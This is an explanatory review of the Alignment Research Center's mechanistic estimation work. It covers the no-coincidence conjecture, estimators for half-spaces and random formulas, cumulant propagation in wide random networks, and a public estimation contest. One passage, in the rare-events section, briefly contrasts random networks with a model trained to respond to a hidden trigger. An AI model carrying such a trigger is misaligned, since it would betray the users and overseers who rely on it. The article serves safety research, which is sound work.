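The 99% figure is itself a large relaxation. Any Boolean formula can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone if the first n bits satisfy the formula, and flips them if they don't. An input that ends in zeros then gives an output that ends in zeros only if it begins with a solution, so the circuit has the property exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that never accepted a wrong circuit would therefore provide short, checkable proofs that formulas have no solution, which would mean NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists think that is false. ARC avoids having to claim anything so strong by letting the verifier wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits.

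ARC wouldn't want an error-free verifier, because the advice is only supposed to show that the property is plausible. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. There are then only 2ⁿ different cases, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit, so the probability of no hit is about 1/e, or 37%. If such a circuit does have the property, there may be no further explanation for it. The verifier has to accept the circuit based on this estimate alone, so it will also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

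### Objections to the conjecture

The tolerance only covers random circuits. Structured circuits are so rare that the verifier could accept all of them, with or without the property, and still reject 99% of random ones. The conjecture could therefore be true for an uninteresting reason. The verifier could accept whenever the advice is a much shorter description of the circuit from which the circuit can quickly be rebuilt. Almost no random circuit has such a description. If every circuit with the property had one, the conjecture would hold, but the verifier would have checked only that the circuit has some structure, not that the structure is related to the property. ARC concedes that the advice need not point to structure in any natural sense, and it thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

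In personal notes called *refuting NCP*, a sceptic similarly expects the principle to hold for many "squishy" (roughly, compressible) systems for dumb reasons, but not in general.

The principle also needs a standard for what counts as outrageous, because anyone who looks at mathematics for long enough will find some unlikely patterns. In an online reply, Hilton proposes counting bits instead of relying on mathematical taste. Ten bits can describe about a thousand possibilities. If each should occur 1% of the time, about ten will occur by chance, and the principle doesn't require a reason for any of them. It applies only when coincidences are much more common than this count predicts.

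Hilton also says ARC would abandon the conjecture if the property turned out not to be rare among random reversible circuits. He thinks this is very unlikely, because it would contradict a widely held belief that such circuits are practically indistinguishable from random shuffles.

ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. It still hopes to find a particular verifier that most people would believe in. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith in the idea that neural networks can be explained, and change its research direction.

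### Wide networks in place of circuits

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a class of random neural networks that could replace them. These networks must behave like random functions, so that different inputs give nearly independent outputs.

Whether they do depends on the activation function σ, the non-linear function that the network applies to each neuron. Take two different inputs and suppose that, in one layer, the values they produce before the activation function have correlation r. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, the correlation in the next layer is

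E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation r. If r is 0, this becomes E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²], which is zero only if the average of σ over a Gaussian is zero.

ReLU fails this test because it is never negative. According to the formula, two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps climbing towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length, which is the defect that made ARC give up ordinary random circuits. Subtracting a constant of about 0.40 from ReLU brings its average to zero, and small correlations then shrink by about 27% with each layer. The function tanh, which is symmetric around zero, works without any adjustment. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the condition is exact, in the sense that correlations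 between inputs die out if and only if the activation function is non-linear and has zero mean. (They rely on a known approximation for wide networks, and they exclude pairs of inputs that are multiples of each other.)

However, the networks are less random than reversible circuits. The dependence between a reversible circuit's outputs is exponentially small, while Dunbar and Aaronson show only that it is polynomially small for networks of reasonable size. A stronger bound might require networks of exponential width.

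They also restate the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. Here the coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. They say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, the property doesn't look rare enough. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks will have no such input, and no verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99% of networks. ARC's version avoids this problem because it has 2²ⁿ relevant inputs, each with the same 2⁻ⁿ chance. Checking only a fixed half of the output values seems to be an easy fix. The expected number of inputs that make all of those values negative is then 2^(n/2), so a network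 with no such input would again be very surprising.

### Intersections of random half-spaces

The no-coincidence conjectures are about whether explanations exist. ARC has made more progress on random problems where no explanation is needed and the only question is whether a mechanistic estimator can match random sampling. The first such problem it solved was to estimate, given k random vectors in n dimensions, the probability that a random point lies in the half-spaces of all k vectors. The half-space of a vector v is the set of points x for which v · x ≥ 0.

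This is also the probability that all k neurons of a one-layer ReLU network with random weights are active at once. If the vectors were exactly orthogonal, the probability would be 2⁻ᵏ. Random vectors are only roughly orthogonal, so the estimator has to account for the deviations.

The Alignment Research Center solves the problem by adding one half-space at a time. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x lies in the t-th half-space and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the average of the product h₁h₂…hₖ.

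1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply it by h₁. The result jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of the half-space, so it is no longer a polynomial.
3. Replace it with the polynomial of degree at most d that comes closest to it in average squared error.
4. Multiply this polynomial by h₂, approximate again, and continue until all k half-spaces are in. The estimate is the exact average of the last polynomial.

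Two half-spaces are enough to see it work. Suppose that the two vectors have a correlation (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.1, which is typical for random vectors in 100 dimensions. Let z₁ and z₂ be the dot products of a random Gaussian point with the two unit vectors. They are standard Gaussian variables with correlation 0.1. The best approximation of degree one to the first step function is

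h₁ ≈ 1/2 + z₁/√(2π).

Multiplying this by h₂ and taking the average gives two terms. The first is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The second is the average of z₁h₂ divided by √(2π), and since z₁ follows z₂ only to the extent of their correlation, the average of z₁h₂ is 0.1/√(2π). The estimate is therefore

1/4 + 0.1/(2π) = 0.26592.

The exact answer is 1/4 + arcsin(0.1)/(2π) = 0.26594. Treating the half-spaces as independent gives 0.25. Random sampling would need roughly 280 million points for its typical error to be as small as the degree-one estimate's error.

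The estimate is so good because of a property of Hermite polynomials, a family that begins 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. Any reasonable function of a Gaussian variable is a sum of these. If we multiply two such sums and take the average, only terms of equal degree contribute, and the contribution of degree j is proportional to the j-th power of the correlation. Dunbar and Aaronson use the same fact to follow correlations through their networks. A step function has no term of degree two, so the first term the estimate leaves out is cubic, and its contribution is multiplied by 0.1³, or one thousandth.

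With two half-spaces, we can use the exact formula and don't need a polynomial. There is no simple formula for many half-spaces, but the estimator can still be used in the same way.

ARC sets the degree d of the estimator's polynomial to the largest value for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the number of samples drawn by the sampling method used for comparison. With n = 100, d is two for ten thousand samples and three for a million. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has on the order of nᵈ coefficients, so the estimator stores at most about as many numbers as the sampling method draws samples.

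*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, an ARC post of May 2026, explains why this is accurate enough. After t steps, the polynomial only has to give the right average once the estimator has multiplied in the remaining half-spaces. The remaining vectors are random and equally likely to point in any direction, so at each high degree j the remaining product is spread across all the patterns of that degree, of which there are on the order of nʲ. Leaving one out therefore adds a squared error of only about 1/nʲ, ignoring constants. The lowest degree ARC leaves out is d + 1, and d is chosen so that n^(d+1) is larger than 1/ε², which keeps the squared error per step below about ε².

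ARC calls this step mechanistic L² sketching. In its general form, the step keeps the features of a function that the random remainder is most likely to pick up and drops the rest. Wu (2025), an undergraduate thesis, introduced the family of deduction–projection estimators, which alternate between an exact step and a simplification like this one.

The estimator has to be as fast as sampling as well as accurate. Linear regression, the obvious way to find the best polynomial, takes about 1/ε⁴ operations with 1/ε² coefficients, far more than sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoided this by using Hermite polynomials instead of ordinary powers. Its algorithm takes about k(log 1/ε)²/ε² operations, and sampling takes about kn/ε². The algorithm is slower than sampling only if ε is extremely small compared with the dimension, a case that ARC cares less about.

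### Random formulas and permanents

The same method works for other problems that involve estimating the average of a product of many simple random factors. In a random 3-CNF formula, each clause is one factor, equal to 1 on inputs that satisfy the clause and 0 on the others. The average of the product is the fraction of inputs that satisfy the whole formula.

Each clause is true on 7/8 of the inputs, so the default estimate for the fraction of inputs that satisfy all k clauses is (7/8)ᵏ. For two clauses this is 49/64, or about 0.766. Suppose both clauses contain the variable x₁. If it has a NOT in front of it in one clause but not in the other, the two clauses can never fail together, and the true fraction is 0.75. If it appears the same way in both, the clauses sometimes fail together, and the fraction is about 0.781. These average out to 49/64, so the default is right on average over random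 formulas but wrong for almost any particular formula in which clauses share variables. The estimator has to make these corrections, which it does by multiplying in one clause at a time and simplifying after each step.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a second algorithm for random formulas, based on simulating random walks. It covers a wider class of functions, in which an adversary may choose the size of every coefficient as long as the signs are random. This is a small step from random instances towards worst-case ones.

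ARC's review of 2025 listed a third solved problem, estimating the permanent of an n × n matrix whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The permanent is the sum of n! products, each of which multiplies n entries, one from each row and column. Dividing the permanent by n! gives the average product, which is a convenient quantity for comparing methods. Averaging N randomly sampled products would estimate it with a squared error of about 1/N.

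ARC concedes in a later post that matching sampling is trivial in this case. Every product is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and over random matrices any two different products are uncorrelated. An estimator that always answers zero therefore has an expected squared error of 1/n! for the average of all n! products, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a 20 × 20 matrix. A million samples would give an error of about 10⁻⁶. The zero estimator's error is over a trillion times smaller even though it ignores the matrix, so matching sampling here is not evidence that an estimator can find structure.

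Permanents of matrices with random 0 and 1 entries are more interesting because their products are never negative, so they can't cancel, and two products that share entries tend to be 1 together. ARC also has an algorithm for these permanents, but it still does worse than random sampling. ARC's algorithms for half-spaces and random formulas roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

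ARC reported in its 2025 review that the half-space algorithm is competitive with sampling in both theory and practice. The details are in internal notes, which ARC released because it wasn't sure when it would write a paper. Outsiders have therefore had less to check than a paper would give them.

### Variants that remain unsolved

The method depends heavily on symmetry. With half-spaces, all directions are equally likely, so the estimator can keep the low-degree terms and ignore the others without examining the particular problem. The Alignment Research Center has no general solution for vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution that favours some directions. It believes it can handle the special case in which the mean vector is the distribution's only special direction, apart from some details. For 0/1 permanents, the symmetry is different and doesn't fit the general theory that covers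 half-spaces and random formulas.

ARC also has no solution for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm. Training could arrange the vectors so that the effects of their small correlations add up, which could make a term that is negligible for random vectors important. ARC doesn't know whether the estimator would need advice in this case or whether the problem is simple enough to solve without it.

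Worst-case formulas are even harder. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of personal notes on ARC's programme, formulates the worst-case problem for 3-CNF formulas using an explanation for each formula and a mechanistic procedure that measures how good the explanation is.

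## Wide random neural networks

The half-space problem involves only one layer of neurons. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues extended mechanistic estimation to random MLPs with several layers. Their algorithm never runs the network on an input, and it beats random sampling by a large factor on wide networks that aren't too deep.

Their networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs. With two hidden layers, for example, the network computes

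M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x)).

The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to initialise a ReLU network. Each input consists of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The estimator receives the weights of one network and has to estimate the average of each output over all inputs.

Most theorists who study random networks fix the input and average over the weights instead. Dunbar and Aaronson did this when they followed the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer. (Physicists call an average over the weights "annealed" and an average for one fixed set of weights "quenched".)

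Averaging over the weights would make the problem trivial, because the answer would always be zero. Flipping the sign of every weight in the last matrix flips the sign of the output, and both versions of the network are equally likely. But the average output of one particular network over its inputs usually isn't zero. In a wide ReLU network with four hidden layers, the square of that average is typically about twice the variance of a single run, so guessing zero is worse than running the network once, and the estimator has to use the actual weights.

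### Cumulant propagation

The algorithm follows a probability distribution through the network rather than individual inputs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with 15 balls on a frictionless pool table, which all start in the left half and move in random directions. Nobody could track the exact joint distribution of all the balls, but each ball's distribution is easy to track if we treat the balls as independent. Within 20 seconds, each ball is almost equally likely to be in either half.

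Neurons in a network share inputs, so an accurate estimator also has to track how they are related, which it does with cumulants. The first cumulant of a neuron is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third cumulant of a single neuron is the average cube of its difference from its mean, which is positive if the distribution has a long tail on the right. There are also third-order cumulants for every combination of three neurons, fourth-order ones for every combination of four, and so on. In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

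The output of a single ReLU neuron is far from Gaussian because it is often exactly zero. But the next matrix multiplication takes weighted sums of n neurons, which are nearly Gaussian when n is large, by the central limit theorem. Their third-order cumulants typically shrink in proportion to 1/n, so an estimator can describe a wide random network accurately with only low-order cumulants.

Cumulant propagation works as follows:

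1. Start with the inputs. They have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, and all their higher cumulants are zero.
2. At a matrix multiplication, update the cumulants with exact formulas. If a layer has mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, then multiplying by W gives the mean Wμ and the covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Updating the third-order cumulants takes three copies of W, and so on.
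3. At an activation function, work out the approximate cumulants of φ(z) from the cumulants of z, up to some maximum order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, multiply by the last matrix, and return the means.

The difficult step is the activation function. Take a single ReLU neuron, and suppose that its value z before the activation function is a standard Gaussian. Half the time the output is zero, and otherwise it is z. Its mean is therefore the integral of z times the Gaussian density from zero upwards, which is

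1/√(2π) = 0.399.

The average of its square is 1/2, half the variance of the full Gaussian, because only the positive half contributes. Its variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

Deeper in the network, z has some other mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the mean output is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σg(μ/σ),

where g is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives 0.399 again. Frey and Hinton published this formula, and a similar one for the variance, in 1999.

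For a network with one hidden layer, the formula gives the exact mean of every hidden neuron, because weighted sums of Gaussian inputs are Gaussian whatever the weights. The last matrix multiplication then gives the exact mean of every output. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) also derives the exact variance, and its results hold for trained weights as well as random ones. With a second hidden layer, the sums in that layer contain ReLU outputs instead of Gaussian inputs, so they are only approximately Gaussian.

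The estimator also has to know how two neurons vary together after the activation function. For this it uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of the Hermite polynomials from the half-space problem. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the expansion begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

The constant term is the mean. Now suppose that two neurons receive standard Gaussian values with correlation r. Only terms of equal degree contribute to the covariance of their outputs, so it is

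0.25r + 0.080r² + 0.007r⁴ + …

In a network of width 256, two different neurons in the same layer typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003. Keeping only the first term, as the algorithm does when K is 2, gives an error of about 2%, and this error shrinks as the network gets wider.

For higher K, the estimator has to combine covariances with third-order and higher cumulants. Wu and colleagues derive a formula that sums over all the ways of linking the neurons through their cumulants. They represent each way as a diagram, much as physicists do in statistical mechanics. Each diagram contributes a product of cumulants and Hermite coefficients. Because they know how fast the cumulants shrink with width, they can identify in advance the diagrams with negligible contributions and leave them out.

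Parts of this method come from earlier work. Wright, Nakahira and Moura derived the covariance formula in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) to track how uncertainty about an input affects a network's output. They built on Gast and Roth (2018), who tracked means and variances but not the covariances between neurons. Fischer and colleagues (2022) explained how to use Hermite expansions with higher cumulants, but implemented and analysed only the version that stops at covariances. Christiano and colleagues (2022) introduced cumulant propagation under that name, for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Wu and colleagues credit all of this work and add an explicit algorithm for any order K, an analysis of its error on wide random networks, and experiments to test it.

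### Neurons that appear twice

The algorithm described so far isn't accurate enough, because it underestimates the variance of each neuron. A neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so when we use the series above to compute its variance, r is 1 instead of 1/16. Keeping only the first term gives a variance of 0.25, which is 27% below the correct value of 0.341, and making the network wider doesn't reduce this error.

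The error also affects the next layer's means. In these networks, the sums in the first hidden layer have a variance of about 2, so the correct variance after the ReLU is 2 × 0.341, or about 0.68. The next matrix roughly doubles this to 1.36. The shortened series gives 0.5 after the ReLU and 1 after the next matrix. If a neuron in the second hidden layer has a sum with a mean of 0.5, its mean output is 0.76 with the correct variance, but 0.70 with the variance from the shortened series. Nearly every neuron in the layer has a similar error, at any width.

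For variances there is an easy solution, which is to calculate the average of the neuron's squared output directly, as in the worked example, and subtract the square of the mean. Wu and colleagues extend this to higher cumulants. Whenever a neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, they treat its square (or a higher power) as a separate variable and take a Hermite expansion of that power. For example, if X and Y are the outputs of two different neurons, the third-order cumulant that contains X twice and Y once equals

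Cov(X², Y) − 2 × E[X] × Cov(X, Y).

Both covariances on the right-hand side are between different neurons, so their series can be safely truncated. Wu and colleagues use the term "power cumulants" for cumulants of such powers.

The algorithm needs a second adjustment when K is odd, because cumulants of order K + 1 in which each neuron appears an even number of times are too large to ignore. When K = 1, the algorithm would otherwise track only means. The covariances between different neurons are small enough to drop, but the variances don't shrink with width, so the algorithm also keeps the layer's average variance. When K = 3, it also keeps one number for the fourth-order cumulants. This number, called a trace, is the sum of the cumulants that contain two neurons twice each and those that contain a single neuron four times. One number is enough because the next weight matrix is random and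 has no preferred direction, so it spreads the details evenly over the next layer.

To test whether these adjustments are necessary, Wu and colleagues removed both and ran the algorithm on networks with four hidden layers. As their analysis predicted, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with random sampling. According to ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers found these details only because they had set out to beat random sampling. Cumulant propagation had existed for four years by then, and the version without the adjustments looks reasonable until someone compares its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute.

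### Accuracy and cost

The maximum order K determines the estimate's accuracy and running time. The squared error here is a rate that omits the constant factor, and the operation counts include only the largest term for a ReLU network.

| K | What the algorithm tracks | Squared error | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the average variance | 1/n | 4n²L | the same |
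| 2 | Means and all covariances | 1/n² | 7n³L | the same |
| 3 | Also third-order cumulants and one fourth-order number | 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | Also all fourth-order cumulants | 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

One run of the network takes about 2n²(L + 1) operations. The version with K = 1 therefore uses fewer operations than two runs, but its squared error shrinks with width as if it had averaged a number of runs proportional to n.

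The last column comes from storing the cumulants more compactly. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 256³ (about 17 million) entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes most of the computing time. But the inputs have no third-order cumulants, and each activation function creates them in a simple form. For example, if neuron A is correlated with B, and B with C, the activation function creates a third-order cumulant of A, B and C from the product of those two covariances. The algorithm can therefore store the table as a list of products and multiply each factor by the weights separately. This gives exactly the same estimate and saves a factor of about n.

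However, each layer lengthens the list, by 6n products when K is 3, so the number of operations grows with the square of the depth. Judging by the largest terms in the table, the factorized form with K = 3 takes roughly a fifth as many operations at width 256 with four hidden layers. This advantage shrinks as the network gets deeper, and when the network is deep enough for its width, the factorized form takes more operations than the unfactorized one.

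Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about these algorithms. Both assume polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of hidden layers, and concern the squared error averaged over random weights as the width n grows.

- The basic version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Random sampling takes time of the same order, so the basic version matches it up to a constant factor.
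- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorized version takes time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

These theorems look less favourable than the table. To reach a squared error of 1/n², sampling needs about n² runs, which take n⁴ operations, while the algorithm with K = 2 needs only about n³. The first theorem guarantees only a tie because it covers every error level and K must be a whole number. An error slightly smaller than 1/n² requires K = 3, which raises the basic version's operation count to about n⁴, the same as sampling. At the most favourable error levels, the basic version is faster than sampling by a factor of n, and the factorized version with K of 3 or more is faster by a factor of n².

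The theorems also require that ε doesn't shrink faster than every power of 1/n, because otherwise K would have to grow without limit.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Wu and colleagues first show how quickly the true cumulants shrink as the width grows. They then show that if the estimates for one layer are accurate to a certain order, the estimates for the next layer are too, because the terms the algorithm drops are small enough and the random weights don't amplify the errors.

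The theorems don't cover the networks in the main experiments, which use ReLU, because ReLU is not a polynomial. The sum over diagrams has finitely many terms for a polynomial activation function but infinitely many for ReLU, and Wu and colleagues don't expect the infinite sum to converge at any fixed width. They do expect the sum of a fixed number of terms to become more accurate as the width grows, which is enough for the algorithm. They believe that the proof can be extended to ReLU with more work, but for now the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

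Cumulant propagation also has a weaker guarantee than sampling. Its error is small only on average over networks with independent random weights, while the error formula for sampling, Var/N, holds for any network, including one that an adversary has designed.

### Experiments against random sampling

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks because asymptotic theorems don't show how well it works at any particular width. They varied the width from 4 to 256, the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, and K from 1 to 4. For each combination, they averaged the squared error over all output neurons and five random networks, using 2³⁴ random samples as ground truth.

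At width 256 and equal compute, the factorized algorithms had around 1,000 times less error than sampling with two hidden layers, and around 10 to 100 times less with four. Sampling would need more compute by the same factor to match their error. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling at K = 4. According to the theory, they would do better than sampling again in wider networks, but the experiments did not go beyond width 256.

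Wu and colleagues also compared their method with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the test inputs more evenly than random draws do. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10, so their method's large gains aren't merely due to an unnecessarily crude baseline.

The error followed the predicted 1/nᴷ curve closely once the networks were wide. In narrow networks the method gave poor estimates, particularly if the networks were also deep, and raising K sometimes made the estimates worse. In some cases the squared error was more than ten times the variance of a single run, so running the network once would have given a better estimate. This is consistent with a series that doesn't converge, where adding terms helps only if the network is wide enough to make those terms small.

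The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and in experiments on deep networks it grew roughly as Lᴷ. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the error by about 4 when K is 2 and by about 16 when K is 4. Sampling error, relative to the variance of a single run, doesn't change with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when the width stays fixed and the required error goes to zero. ARC later ran a public contest on deep random networks.

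The results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU) and tanh. The tanh networks needed random biases (constants added to each hidden layer). Without them, reversing the sign of the input would reverse the sign of the output, and every average would be exactly zero.

The researchers didn't have simple formulas for these two functions, as they did for ReLU, so they approximated the necessary integrals by evaluating the function at 100 fixed points. They concede in a footnote that this is arguably not a mechanistic method. This matters little in practice, because the integrals are one-dimensional and easy to compute in many ways.

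The reported gains also depend on how operations are counted. The order of the neurons in a cumulant doesn't matter, so a full table of fourth-order cumulants contains most values 24 times. The researchers' code does much of the redundant work this creates, but they leave it out of their counts, reasoning that better code could avoid it. In a wide network, the official count for the basic version's largest matrix multiplications at K = 4 is about 5/32 of the operations the code performs.

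On B200 graphics processors, the algorithms are still faster than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but their advantage is generally smaller in clock time than in operation count, and ARC acknowledges that they are often slower. The causes are the redundant work and the few slow steps that dominate the running time, and neither looks fundamental. Still, the advantage Wu and colleagues have demonstrated is in the number of necessary operations, and sampling might well be the faster way to get the average output of a four-layer network today.

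### Rare events in random networks

ARC is mainly interested in events that are too rare to sample. To create such events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, which outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. This probability varies between neurons and between networks because the weights are random, and Wu and colleagues sorted the cases into seven groups by probability. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, three with ReLUs and one with the threshold.

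They ran the factorized algorithm with K = 3, which used about as many operations as N = 5,695 random samples. Its relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1/N. It remained better than all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method did significantly better than always guessing zero.

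Two of the alternatives use random samples more cleverly. One uses them to estimate the mean and variance of the value that goes into the threshold, and assumes this value is Gaussian. The other also estimates the third cumulant and uses it to correct the Gaussian estimate. For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation did best, followed by the method with the third cumulant and then the purely Gaussian one. So the third cumulant helps, and calculating it from the weights gives a better estimate than sampling it.

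A small example shows why the third cumulant matters so much for rare events. Suppose that a value has mean 0 and variance 1. If it is Gaussian, it exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If it also has a third cumulant of 0.1, which is a slight skew to the right, the first correction from the Hermite expansion is

(0.1/6) × (3² − 1) × g(3) = 0.00059.

This raises the probability by 44%. At a threshold of 5, the same skew roughly triples it. The further out the threshold is, the more a small departure from a Gaussian affects the probability. Presumably the method eventually fails because the cumulants it leaves out become important too.

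The advantage over sampling is larger for rare events than for ordinary averages, which is encouraging. But the rare events in these networks occur when many small random contributions happen to add up to an unusually large sum. A model that responds only to a specific trigger is different, because its response depends on a structure that training put there, and networks with random weights don't contain such structures.

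### Training a network on mechanistic estimates

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, estimates the network's average error on a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this many times with new batches. Cumulant propagation calculates its estimate with smooth formulas, so one can work out how the estimate would change with each weight. Wu and colleagues can therefore adjust the weights to reduce the estimate without any examples, which they call mechanistic training.

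ARC hopes that mechanistic training would produce safer models, because a good mechanistic estimate would account for dangerous events too rare to occur in any training batch.

For their very small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, which is known as distillation. Both networks had 16 inputs, four hidden layers and 16 outputs. The training aimed to minimise the average squared difference between their outputs on Gaussian inputs.

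This quantity depends on both networks at once, so the researchers treated them as one larger network with two separate halves that receive the same input. They used cumulant propagation with K = 2 to estimate the means, variances and covariances of all the outputs. If A is an output of the teacher and B is the corresponding output of the student, then

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

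They trained for 256 steps and compared the result with stochastic gradient descent using batches of 36 examples, which used about the same amount of compute per step. They tuned the step size separately for each method.

Mechanistic distillation worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Both methods reduced the error enough to show that the student had learned something about how the teacher's outputs vary with the input, not just their averages.

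Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, mechanistic estimates come with good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts. Second, batch estimates are noisy but right on average, so their errors partly cancel out over many steps, while mechanistic estimates have no noise but may be consistently too high or too low, in which case their errors can add up.

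Fischer and colleagues had already trained small models this way on data such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the cumulants of the images in each class instead of the individual images. The distillation experiment uses no real data, but it directly compares this method with ordinary training using the same amount of compute. It doesn't test the claim about safety, because the training objective contained no rare and dangerous event for the student to avoid.

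## A public contest on deep random networks

Wu and colleagues' method gets worse as networks get deeper. Soon after they published it, ARC opened the problem to the public in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Participants write programs that estimate a random MLP's average activations from its weights.

ARC ran the contest because it was confident that its methods could be improved significantly. Participants may use any method, including sampling, since ARC wants whatever works best. But ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

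### The task and the score

A warm-up round opened on 28 May 2026 with networks of eight hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. Phase 1 followed on 18 June with 32 layers of the same width, as announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The weights and inputs follow the same Gaussian distributions as in Wu and colleagues' experiments. An entry returns an estimate for every neuron, but only the estimates for the last layer count towards the score.

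Cumulant propagation has two problems with networks of this shape. The error bound that Wu and colleagues conjectured depends on L/n, the ratio of depth to width. With four layers of 256 neurons, L/n is 1/64, so each additional order of cumulants can help a great deal. With 32 layers, L/n is 1/8, so each additional order can help less. The factorized version that tracks third-order cumulants (K = 3) would also exceed the Phase 1 budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, since it needs about 5.2 × 10¹¹.

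That budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. If an entry exceeds it, AIcrowd replaces its estimates with zeros. Otherwise the score is

squared error × fraction of the budget used,

where lower is better and any fraction below 10% counts as 10%. For random sampling, doubling the number of runs halves the error and doubles the cost, so the score stays the same. AIcrowd's own sampling reference scores 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. From here on, all scores are in units of 10⁻⁷, so random sampling scores 6.47.

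Phase 1 has $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 has $100,000. In each phase, 80% of the money goes to the three best scores and 20% to the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC chooses at its discretion. AIcrowd ranks entries for the score prizes on networks that participants haven't seen. It was still re-running the Phase 1 entries when it announced Phase 2, and no final results for either phase appear to be public as of early October 2026. The figures below therefore come from public leaderboards, mostly as participants reported them.

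### Phase 1 entries that avoided sampling

AIcrowd gave participants a working example of covariance propagation, which is cumulant propagation with K = 2. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a participant's write-up, reports that the example scored 66.2, ten times worse than random sampling.

Participants found several ways to improve covariance propagation. The simplest was to multiply every estimate by about 0.992, because the method overestimates the last layer's averages by a nearly constant factor. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* reports a score of 24.5 with this correction. Other participants have found almost the same constant, but nobody has been able to derive it.

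*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* went further and reached about 16.5. The team kept the third-order cumulants and used the covariances and a few fitted numbers to rebuild the fourth-order ones in each layer, so it did not have to store the full fourth-order table. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an LLM-assisted survey by another participant, relays the team's comparison on 30 networks. The error was 77% lower than with factorized K = 3 and 48% lower than with K = 4, using about 1/200 of the compute of K = 4. The error was still too high to compete with sampling.

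Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained a network to carry the statistics from layer to layer and scored 19.5. According to jamesrahenry, Pepper later found that the design's central learned mechanism had almost no effect on the estimates, although it used 61% of the computation.

The scoring rule makes covariance propagation look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues count it as using about 1.4% of the budget, but AIcrowd treats it as using 10%. When jamesrahenry compared it with sampling at roughly equal compute, the two had nearly the same error at the Phase 1 shape (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.38). With 12 layers, covariance propagation had lower error at every width tested. Sampling caught up at a depth of under 24 layers at width 64, but needed at least 48 layers at width 1,024.

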